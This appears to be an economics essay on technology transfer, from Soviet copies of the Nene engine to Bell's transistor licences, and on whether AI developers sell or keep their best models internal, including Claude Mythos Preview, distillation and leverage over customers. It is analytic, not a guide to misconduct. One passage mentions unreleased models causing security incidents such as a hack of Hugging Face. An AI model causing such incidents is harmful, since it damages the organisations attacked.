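In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union ordered 20 jet engines from Britain, a mix of Rolls-Royce Nenes and Derwents. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Britain had large debts and wanted Soviet timber, and Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any buyer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that copies might appear in three to five years. The government later told Parliament that the Nene was no longer secret and that refusing the sale would have gone against its export policy (Hansard, 1948).

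Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Nene and 30 Derwent jet engines, according to Hansard (1949), and got a promise that they wouldn't be used for military purposes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West*. Two Soviet inspectors also checked final assembly and testing in 1947, and the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* mentions that the Soviets received technical documentation. Soviet engineers were already good at copying foreign technology. They had reproduced German jet engines after the war, and took about three years to copy the American B-29 bomber from three planes that had made emergency landings in Siberia.

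The Soviets copied the Nene engine slightly faster than Bevin had feared. In July 1948 they had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with a Nene in it. By October 1949, less than three years after the first delivery, the plane had reached squadrons and factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the engine, according to a minister's statement in Flight International.

The same minister put Britain's lead in 1946 at about five years. Duncan Sandys, the supply minister, thought the sale had cut that lead by about two years (Hansard, 1953). Both were Conservatives talking about a Labour government's decision, so they had some reason to exaggerate the loss.

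A two-year delay would have mattered a lot, though. The MiG-15 would have reached squadrons in October 1951, more than a year into the Korean War. Soviet factories were actually building over 200 a month by 1950, and the F-86 was the only American fighter that could match the MiG-15.

Without the sale, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a good jet fighter, only later. In May 1954 it flew bombers over Red Square with newer, axial-flow engines that appeared more powerful than the best British engine on the Comet airliner. Soviet engineers had developed these engines without buying any from the West. British manufacturers were already abandoning the Nene's older type of design, according to The Spectator (1953). Although the Nene was going out of date, the sale saved the Soviet Union time just before the Korean War.

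### The transistor in Japan

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 and offered licences to other companies from 1952. The government was suing to break up AT&T, whose managers didn't want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices. Some of Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the device.

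At a 1951 meeting, some 300 scientists and engineers learned what a transistor could do but little about how to build one, according to PBS's *Sharing the Technology*. Companies had to pay to learn how. A licence cost $25,000, which counted towards later royalties, and the first licensees could attend a nine-day course that included a factory visit.

One buyer was the company that became Sony, then a small Japanese maker of tape recorders. It had hired many young engineering graduates, EEJournal reports, but it understood very little about semiconductors when it got its licence in 1954, according to EBSCO's *Sony Develops the Pocket-Sized Transistor Radio*. Early transistors worked best at low frequencies, so Sony had to do more research before it could make a good radio. The Computer History Museum's *1952* dates Sony's first American radio sales to March 1955, only four months after an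 American company advertised the first transistor radio. Sony's 1957 pocket model sold more than 1.5 million units.

Sony would probably have entered the business even without the licence. The 1956 antitrust settlement made Bell's existing patents free, including to foreign companies, so the licence may have brought Sony's start forward by about two years. Bell didn't sell radios, so it lost no business to Sony. It also kept inventing, and in 1959 two of its researchers built the type of transistor that later chips use by the billion.

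In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2021), Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger measured how far the licences spread the technology. They compared how often later patents cited 72 of Bell's transistor patents with how often they cited other companies' patents from the same year and field that had equally many citations before 1952. After the licensing began, citations of the transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group.

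Companies that had attended Bell's courses increased their citations by about 600%, and the rest by about 100%. But the second group was so much larger that it produced two thirds of the total increase. The attendees had chosen to come, or Bell had chosen them, so the courses can't account for the whole difference. Citations didn't rise further when the royalty fell to zero in 1956, so access seems to have mattered more to these companies than price.

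### The order that opened Bell's patents

The 1956 settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of unexpired American patents, in fields from telephones to machine tools. It also barred AT&T from every business except telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses the settlement to estimate how much the patents had held back other inventors.

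They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents owned by others. Each match had the same publication year, field and number of citations up to 1949. Leaving out the error term, they then estimated

C = α + β₁B + β₂P + β₃BP,

where C is the number of citations a patent receives from other companies in a year. B is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other. P is 1 in the years 1955 to 1960 and 0 in 1949 to 1954. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more Bell's citations changed than everyone else's, which is the effect of the settlement if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

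The estimates were α = 0.183, β₁ = −0.004, β₂ = −0.064 and β₃ = 0.020. Without the settlement, a Bell patent would have received 0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year. It received 0.135, or 17% more. Citations to the two groups of patents had moved together until 1954, the year Bell proposed opening its patents. Companies that already had agreements to use Bell's patents didn't start citing them more, which makes it less likely that something else caused the rise.

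Small, young companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and all others by only 6%. But citations did not increase in telephone equipment. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a competitor that could use the patents for free still had nobody to sell to. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also find a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

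Bell therefore gave away its designs without losing its main market. An AI developer couldn't count on keeping its market, because it doesn't own its customers. Patents are public documents, so companies could read Bell's designs before 1956, even if they couldn't freely use them. The 17% therefore measures the effect of letting companies use published knowledge, and revealing a secret could have a much larger effect.

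### High-speed trains for China

In 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited foreign companies to bid on building 200 trains that could travel at up to 200 kilometres an hour. Alstom of France, Siemens of Germany, Bombardier of Canada and Kawasaki of Japan all bid. They had to assemble the trains through local joint ventures and transfer technology for systems such as brakes and train control, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology*. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High-Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* adds that they also had to hand over later improvements and leave their Chinese partners able to work independently.

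The terms were harsh, but a company that refused them could expect a competitor to accept, as in the earlier example of two companies that both license. Gateway House reports that Kawasaki's deal was worth $740 million and included training for Chinese engineers. Its customer, the state-owned manufacturer CSR, later planned to export its own bullet trains.

China was a technically capable buyer. It had two large train manufacturers, and its engineers had already built an experimental train, the China Star, that exceeded 320 kilometres an hour in 2002. Zheng, Meng and He (2012) credited China with building the world's longest and fastest high-speed network in seven years. *High-speed rail in China* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) called the country a global leader in the industry.

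The transfer itself seems to have helped. *International technology transfer and domestic innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2015) found that after 2004, patents related to high-speed rail grew faster in cities whose companies received the technology than in other railway cities. China's decision to buy foreign technology was abrupt, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the purchase from those of the country's general growth.

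Taiwan gives some idea of what might have happened in China without a technology transfer. It bought Japanese trains for a line that opened in 2007 and was still ordering new ones from Japan in 2023. The Chinese ministry had at first considered a similar arrangement. But Taiwan's one line was too small a market to support a train industry, whereas China had engineers, a working prototype and a huge market. China would probably have developed its own fast trains anyway, perhaps several years later.

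The sellers may have lost more than they earned. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) points out that only a few companies make high-speed trains and they need large orders to pay for research. If Chinese competitors take those orders, the sellers have less to spend on the next generation. ITIF, a think tank, campaigns against China's industrial policies, but its reasoning here is sound. A sale can increase research funding for a few years and then reduce it for much longer.

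### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

For decades, British law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting many kinds of machinery. An official notice in The Gazette extended the penalties to anyone who shipped machines or tools for making cotton, steel or iron goods, or models or plans of them. Half of each fine went to whoever brought the case.

Skilled workers often carried the knowledge abroad anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the design in England. Slater's American backers had money and a mill, but they had already tried and failed to spin cotton by machine, and they lacked someone who knew how to make the machines work. British lace makers likewise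 took their trade to France after 1815.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that Britain's bans on skilled workers leaving and on machinery exports became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite officials' great ingenuity. Parliament let skilled workers leave in 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery until 1843. Between those years, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that a British company needed special permission to export.

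The British government banned machinery exports to stop foreigners from using the machines to compete with British manufacturers. The mathematician Charles Babbage objected in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed the interests of machine makers. They lost foreign customers, while the ban protected British mill owners. Anthropic gives up its own revenue when it refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies, but if a government banned such sales, AI developers would be in a similar position to the machine makers.

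The bans may still have slowed other countries down, since an emigrant who remembered how a machine was built was less useful to them than a shipload of machines. Britain remained the leading industrial country for decades, but this is weak evidence that the bans worked, because Britain also had cheap coal, a large merchant fleet and far more experienced mechanics than any other country.

### Jet engines and lithography machines that buyers didn't copy

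Airline mechanics have been taking jet engines apart for decades, yet no airline has become a serious engine maker. Owning an engine reveals little because the critical technology is in the design, materials and manufacturing processes, according to an appendix to a National Academies report on export controls. Turbine blades, for example, work in gas hotter than their melting point. A mechanic can measure a blade's shape and cooling holes but can't see how the manufacturer grew the metal as a single crystal, or how many earlier versions failed.

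British officials had relied on the same distinction after the war. According to a secret paper in the History Commons collection, normal security and commercial rivalry effectively protected manufacturing knowledge, even when a British factory was mass-producing an engine.

China has been slow to catch up in jet engines even though it wants to build them. The airlines' failure to catch up proves little, because they don't want to build engines. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* traces China's effort to build military engines to British sales of engine technology in the 1970s, followed by Russian help after the Soviet Union collapsed. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, an American-French company, about fifty years after Chinese airlines began flying Western jets. The Soviet Union copied the Nene much faster, but the Nene was a far simpler engine.

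The Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has bought them since the 1980s, and still does, even though it knows more about making advanced chips than anyone. ASML's most advanced machines make extreme ultraviolet light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. The German company Zeiss supplies the mirrors, and ASML's engineers help keep the machines running in customers' factories. To build its own, TSMC would have to recreate that network of suppliers and decades of tests, and it has little reason to, since ASML sells to it willingly.

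China has a much stronger reason, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship it an extreme ultraviolet machine. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of ASML's older machines instead. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine with help from former ASML engineers. Like Slater, these engineers seem to have brought knowledge that the buyers couldn't purchase. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet produced working chips.

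### The cases side by side

| Case | What the buyer received | Buyer's earlier ability | How far it caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines, Soviet Union | Machines and some documents | High | Mass-produced a near-exact copy in under three years |
| Transistor, Sony | Designs | Good engineers, little knowledge of the field | Sold competitive radios after about a year |
| Bell's free patents, other companies | Designs | Varied | 17% more citations, but no increase in telephone equipment |
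| High-speed trains, China | Machines, designs and training | High | A global leader within twelve years |
| High-speed trains, Taiwan | Machines | Low | Still importing 16 years after opening |
| Cotton machinery, United States | Nothing legally, but skilled emigrants | Fairly low | First successful mill 21 years after the English patent |
| Jet engines, airlines | Machines and maintenance | Low | Never tried |
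| Lithography, TSMC | Machines and maintenance | High in chips, low in lithography | Never tried |

The buyers that caught up fastest already had good engineers, which fits the earlier evidence on absorptive capacity. They also wanted to make the product themselves. Designs and training helped, but the Soviet Union caught up mostly by using finished engines. An API customer receives only a service, which was not true of any of these buyers, so the closest comparisons are the airlines and TSMC.

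People remember the Nene jet engine because Soviet copies of it powered fighters that shot down American planes. The French company Hispano-Suiza also made the Nene under licence, but hardly anyone cites that sale as a warning. Catching up therefore looks more common in well-known cases than it is. Suppose there were 100 sales of advanced technology and the buyer caught up in 10 of them. If historians wrote about 9 of those 10 and only 5 of the other 90, a reader would see buyers catch up in 9 of 14 cases, or 64%, when the true rate was 10%.

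Sellers also choose their customers, which can bias the record the other way. If they usually refuse the buyers most likely to catch up, the sales that take place will look safer than sales in general. The studies of Bell's patents avoid part of this problem because they include patents that nobody built on as well as the famous ones. But they cover one company in one country, and they measure citations, which can rise a lot without anyone overtaking the leader.

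### What carries over to metered AI

Customers of a hosted model cannot take it apart, but the Soviet Union could measure every part of the Nene jet engines it bought from Britain. A handful of engines would have been enough to copy the design. A customer trying to distill a hosted model, by training its own model on the answers, may need millions of them, and the seller can close the customer's account before it has them all. Britain could only stop shipping more engines, which by January 1948 made no difference.

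But distillation has no equivalent for jet engines, since an engine's thrust doesn't help anyone build another engine. The airline case is therefore a good guide to what a bank might learn from an AI service, but not to what a competing developer such as Moonshot might learn. A competing developer is more like the Soviet engine makers, although it sees less of the product.

Licensing weights is more like selling the Nene engine, except that weights are easier to copy. Soviet factories needed nearly three years to reproduce the engine, while anyone with a file of weights can copy it exactly in hours. In both cases, having a copy doesn't give the buyer the next design. That mattered less in 1949, when the Nene was still good enough to win air battles, than it would for a model that might be out of date in six months.

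Britain tried to sell a machine while keeping control of it, much as an AI developer might when it hosts a model abroad. In the early 1950s it wanted to export Comet airliners with the Avon, a newer engine than the Nene. British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for the first 18 months, and spare engines would be stored abroad only in buildings that Britain owned and supervised. Smithsonian magazine reports that American officials still thought the engine technology would leak. An American negotiator also admitted that his country's aircraft industry, which had no jet airliner, was pressing for restrictions.

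The plan was never really tested, because Comets broke up in the air from metal fatigue and Britain lost its lead in airliners during the years it took to fix the problem. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union developed its own axial-flow engines, so even perfect safeguards would have protected technology the Soviets didn't need.

Technology also spreads when skilled people leave. Two of Bell's leading transistor researchers left in the 1950s, one to join Texas Instruments and the other to start his own company. An AI leader that cuts off its customers but loses its best researchers may end up like Britain in the 1820s, which kept its machines at home while its mechanics moved abroad.

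## Keeping the best models for internal use

Before 1843, a British manufacturer could ship a machine abroad, if the law allowed it, or keep it at home. An AI developer has more choices because it keeps control of a model while customers use it. It can use a model privately for some months and then release it. It can sell the public a weaker version, or sell the full version only to selected customers. It can sell products it makes with the model, such as a drug candidate or software, without letting outsiders use the model. Or it can keep both the model and its results.

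| Choice | Sales the developer gives up | What a rival can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Those it would have made during the delay | The full model's answers, but later |
| Weaker public version | Customers who need the missing abilities | The weaker version's answers |
| Selected customers only | Most of the market | Little, unless a customer passes it on |
| Products but not the model | All metered access | The products |
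| Internal use alone | All of them | Whatever leaks through staff, theft or publications |

Developers combine these choices. In June 2026, Anthropic began selling the same model in two forms, according to Amazon's cloud business (AWS, 2026). Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which included classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Only a small group of customers could buy Claude Mythos 5, which did not include them. The developer's own staff may have even fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, designed to comply with any request.

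An internal-only model is one that its developer uses but doesn't offer to customers. Such a model may be on its way to release or stay internal for good, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Outsiders usually can't tell which.

### What researchers expected in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 about models that can speed up AI research. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed. Seven came from a search for relevant papers, eight from conference workshops, and ten from personal contacts and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The sample wasn't random, and people who agree to a long interview about AI improving itself probably take the idea more seriously than the 157 who didn't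 take part.

Seventeen of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twenty people gave a clear answer about whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, for example that it would vary by company.

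The 17 expected a trend, while the ten made a prediction about one kind of model. Someone could expect the trend and still think companies would sell some research models late or in a weaker form. The ten were half of those who answered clearly, but only 40% of everyone interviewed. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and the study didn't measure whether another coder would have sorted them the same way.

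| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 |
| Limited computing power | 10 |
| Stopping abilities from spreading | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Financial pressure | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |
| Business model and culture | 6 |
| Customers' knowledge of their own fields | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

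One interview can count towards several rows, including rows on opposite sides, so the table doesn't show how many people each reason persuaded.

One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. At the 85% margin that SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic, selling the same computing power would bring in about $670,000. If the guess is right, the developer should keep the computing power for its own research, even if it could immediately replace what it sold.

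A start-up founder, however, said that "holding a model back is expensive" because the leading companies had to raise another $20 billion every year and needed to show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading company thought the US government would step in if a developer tried to hoard its best models, and that "the FBI would raid them". The researcher also said that AI companies have a lot to gain from trading with their customers, who know much more than they do about every field except AI.

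The need for money has changed since then. Anthropic had $131 billion in October 2026, so it could afford to withhold a model for a while. But it now has public shareholders, who paid a price that makes sense only if its revenue keeps growing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

At the start of April 2026, about seven months after the interviews, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations. It gave cybersecurity rather than competition as its reason. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's explanation that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted to give the people who defend important software a head start.

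Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven partners that got access to the model at launch, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. By then, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. It cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage.

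Anthropic gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which develop competing models, so it clearly wasn't choosing partners just to protect its technical lead. They received it for defensive security work, which probably limited what they learned from it about building AI.

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It had no plans to sell the model to everyone, but its eventual goal was for users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", as quoted in WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*.

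| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February or earlier | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview |
| Start of April | Anthropic announces the model and gives about 50 organisations access |
| By 30 April | British government testers find that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, is about as good at cyberattacks |
| Start of June | Anthropic expands access to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
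| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, its first public model of the same class |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, is the source for the February date. It found that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement. From that date, the public waited at least 15 weeks for a model of this class. Anthropic had said that it needed stronger cybersecurity safeguards first, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Soon after the June release, government limits interrupted sales of Fable 5, but Anthropic later resumed sales. The less restricted line stayed closed to most customers, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

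The security reason for withholding Mythos Preview weakened quickly. GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company's network, although the network had no active defences (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. Schneier (2026) added that a smaller, cheaper model could do as well with more help from its user (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*). Anthropic's chosen defenders therefore had a head start of about a month at most.

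But GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview only in cybersecurity. When Fable 5 came out in June, it was still well ahead of GPT-5.5 in general use. So Anthropic kept a broad lead to itself for longer than it was alone in having the dangerous cybersecurity ability that had justified withholding the model.

Anthropic's own staff benefited in the meantime. In a March poll of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Anthropic thinks the real gain was smaller.

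Anthropic also kept the methods behind the model private. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, concludes that Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Anthropic credited the gains to human researchers rather than AI assistance, but declined to publish the details that would support this.

### How far ahead the internal models are

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. This is one person's forecast, but public evidence suggests a similar lag. Developers have long used models internally before releasing them. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Maheshwari and colleagues describe weeks or months of internal use as normal.

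The best measurements are for Anthropic. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR to compare the company's best internal model with its best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about five points on the chart's capability index. If those points are comparable to Epoch AI's, that is a little over four months of progress at the long-run rate of 14 points a year.

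But Anthropic may be moving faster than that. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied the company for 11 weeks and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. At double the long-run rate, five points would take about two months. METR's estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests. The chart also dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a small team may have had it sooner.

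Less is public about the other developers. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. Customers still may not have been able to buy anything as good, because Anthropic had publicly documented Mythos Preview by then but wasn't selling it to the public. Public models also had at least two months to catch up before the comparison date.

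By November the gap seems to have been larger. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and gave no figure for the gap. But OpenAI confirmed that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

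The same lag will matter more if progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with numbers from a forecasting model. In June 2028, the best internal model is forecast to make software research 2.8 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 times and 9 times, so outsiders with a three-month lag would work at about a ninth of the insiders' speed. These forecasts are very speculative, and according to the post, they probably overstate the gap for outsiders, many of whom work in fields where AI helps less.

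### Selling the second-best model

Kokotajlo, who took the hoarder's side in the 2019 debate, has since described how a hoarder could also earn money. In an exchange about an imaginary company with the world's only superintelligent AI, he argued that the company would keep its best AI in-house and sell its second-best. Customers would still buy the second-best because everyone else's AI would be far worse. The company would spend the income on materials and labour until its own automated industry outgrew the rest of the economy.

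The other participant in the exchange doubted that the company could do this alone. It would still want help from firms such as ASML, whose lithography machines nobody else makes. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with one of the company's competitors instead. Kokotajlo thought the company could get round this by buying ASML or hiring away its suppliers. This argument also depends on the size of the lead, because a longer lead would make ASML wait longer for another seller.

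Keeping the best model for internal use works only if the leader's second-best model is better than everything its rivals sell. Suppose a leader has an internal model that scores 180 on Epoch AI's index and sells one that scores 174. If the best rival model on the market scores 169, the leader can keep its best model and still sell the best product. If a rival releases a model that scores 178, the leader has to release its internal model or lose customers.

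In late 2026 the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied, and both companies reportedly had much better unreleased models. Neither loses many customers by holding back as long as the other does the same. But each could take business from the other by releasing first, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to wait.

### A narrow lead and the products it could build

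Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, made a different case for keeping the best models internal in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026). If one or two developers have a long lead, he argued, they should sell their models at a high markup. If several developers have equally good models, they should compete on the products they build with them. But a developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its top model and use it to build products that competitors using older models can't match. Anthropic and OpenAI had narrow leads at the time, and both were already selling products, such as coding tools, that compete with their own customers.

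Kantrowitz admits that keeping the best models for internal use would probably destroy a developer's API revenue, which is a serious problem for a company about to sell shares. A narrow lead would also give the developer only a brief advantage. If a rival catches up in four months and a good product takes three to build, the advantage lasts one month. After that, every software company the developer refused to supply can buy an equally good model from the rival. Withholding the model would be worthwhile only if customers who adopted the product in that month found it hard to leave.

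Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview that month. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said, and called the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which fits what he said. But he didn't say how soon models should be released, so a company could agree with him and still keep each one internal for half a year.

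### How the costs and benefits may change

The research formula used earlier gives a rough estimate of what a leader gains by withholding a model. Suppose the leader withholds its best model for three months, and a rival that would have bought it uses the next best instead. If AI speeds up 60% of research, fivefold with the best model and threefold with the next best, the rival loses about 12 days. If AI speeds up 99% of research, fiftyfold with the best model and tenfold with the next best, the rival loses more than two months.

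A leader that keeps its best model for internal use loses sales. If Anthropic had withheld its newest model in the third quarter of 2026 and a fifth of its revenue had gone to competitors, it would have lost about $2.9 billion after serving costs. That is about 40% of what it appears to have spent on research and other computing that quarter. Few developers would give up that much to delay a rival by 12 days, but some might do so for a two-month delay.

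Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to hold their models back more as AI takes over more research. To release a model, a developer has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and train the model in skills that AI research doesn't need, such as making slides. That work takes time away from the next model. New releases may also provoke a political reaction if each one puts more people out of work. Selling today's models may seem unimportant to a company that expects to earn much more by being first to superintelligence.

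Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* disagreed about whether a company could manage without releasing new models to the public. One asked how the company would keep its revenue growing exponentially. The post's author replied that more customers could adopt existing models, that investors could see private demonstrations, and that a government might pay. But the author gave only about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale.

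Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. Customers would then get the model before the developer's own researchers could use it for this work, which reverses the usual order. Rivals could also use it for AI research before the leader could, so Patel would allow the public version to refuse such work.

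Patel argues, mainly on safety grounds, that a model too risky for the public is also too risky to build its own successor. Anthropic similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But the risks differ, because a developer can vet its employees, while any public model will have some customers who want to use it for crime. A model could therefore be reasonably safe to use inside the lab but unsafe to sell to the public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is delaying a release for safety or to protect its lead.

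### Signs that a developer is hoarding

If a company kept its best models for internal use, its computing costs would probably grow faster than its sales. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with using more of its computing internally, but its expensive short-term rentals would have had the same effect. Separate figures for the chip-hours used for customers and for internal work would be much more informative than total computing costs.

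Longer gaps between releases would be another sign. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, had Fable 5.1 on sale by September and released Fable 5.2 in November, so its public releases haven't obviously slowed. But frequent releases don't show that a company is selling its best model. As a reply to *Model access for third-parties* pointed out, a company could keep improving and distilling its models for sale without selling the largest one from its newest training run. It would be more worrying if a company's public scores rose slowly while its research seemed to be speeding up.

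Research results can also reveal a hidden model if nobody can produce similar results with public models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of mathematical proofs. But both companies chose to publicise this work. A company that wanted to hide its lead could use the same abilities to design chips or improve its training methods and publish nothing. Accidents are harder to hide, and unreleased models caused some of the year's most serious security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

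Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice, require developers to report on the risks of internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers also disclose how the abilities of their internal and public models differ, and what they use the internal models for.

Developers will resist sharing details that could help their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing only each model's score and the date staff first used it would reveal much less about a developer's methods, and would still let anyone calculate how far the public models were behind the internal ones.

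## Access that can be withdrawn as leverage over customers and allies

Selling hosted access to a model gives the developer leverage over customers who rely on it, meaning the power to change their conduct by threatening to withdraw or worsen their access. A developer that keeps its best model internal gains no such leverage from it, because no customers depend on that model. A sale can therefore make the buyer more productive and still add to the seller's power over the buyer.

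In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways a country gains power from trade. Through the supply effect, it gets goods that make it stronger. Through the influence effect, it gains influence over partners that would struggle without the trade. The more a partner gains from trade, the more it would lose if the trade stopped, so a country can build influence by offering generous terms.

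Influence also requires lopsided dependence. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. An AI developer with thousands of business customers is in Germany's position. If it cut off the bank in the earlier examples, it would lose a tiny share of its revenue, but the bank's loan department could be stopped for weeks.

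In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied similar reasoning to networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can monitor its traffic or deny others access to it. Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained SWIFT's records after the September 2001 attacks, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

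Frontier AI services are also hubs, because a few companies' data centres serve customers worldwide. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it holds a recent record of their work, which the American government could try to obtain. In June 2026 the government used the other power that hubs give it and denied access.

### A limit on leverage

A customer won't give up more to keep its access than it would lose without it. Let V be the yearly value of access after paying for it, B the yearly value of the best substitute, and K the one-off cost of switching. A cut-off costs the customer

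V − B + K

in the first year and V − B in each later year.

Suppose access is worth 100 a year to a customer, the best substitute is worth 80 a year, and switching costs a one-time 15. If the seller cuts off access, the customer loses 35 in the first year and 20 in each year after that, or 75 over three years. The seller can't extract a concession worth more than 75 by threatening a three-year cutoff, and it will extract less if the customer doubts the threat.

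| Situation | V | B | K | First-year loss | Later yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 80 | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Rival or open model nearly as good | 100 | 95 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Second supplier already connected | 100 | 80 | 3 | 23 | 20 |
| Deep integration | 150 | 80 | 60 | 130 | 70 |
| All American models withdrawn | 100 | 65 | 15 | 50 | 35 |

Competition reduces a seller's leverage by improving the substitutes available to customers. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so many customers are probably close to the second row. Integration increases the seller's leverage. A bank that has rebuilt its loan department around one model benefits more from that model, but would have more to rebuild if it switched.

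### The June 2026 restrictions

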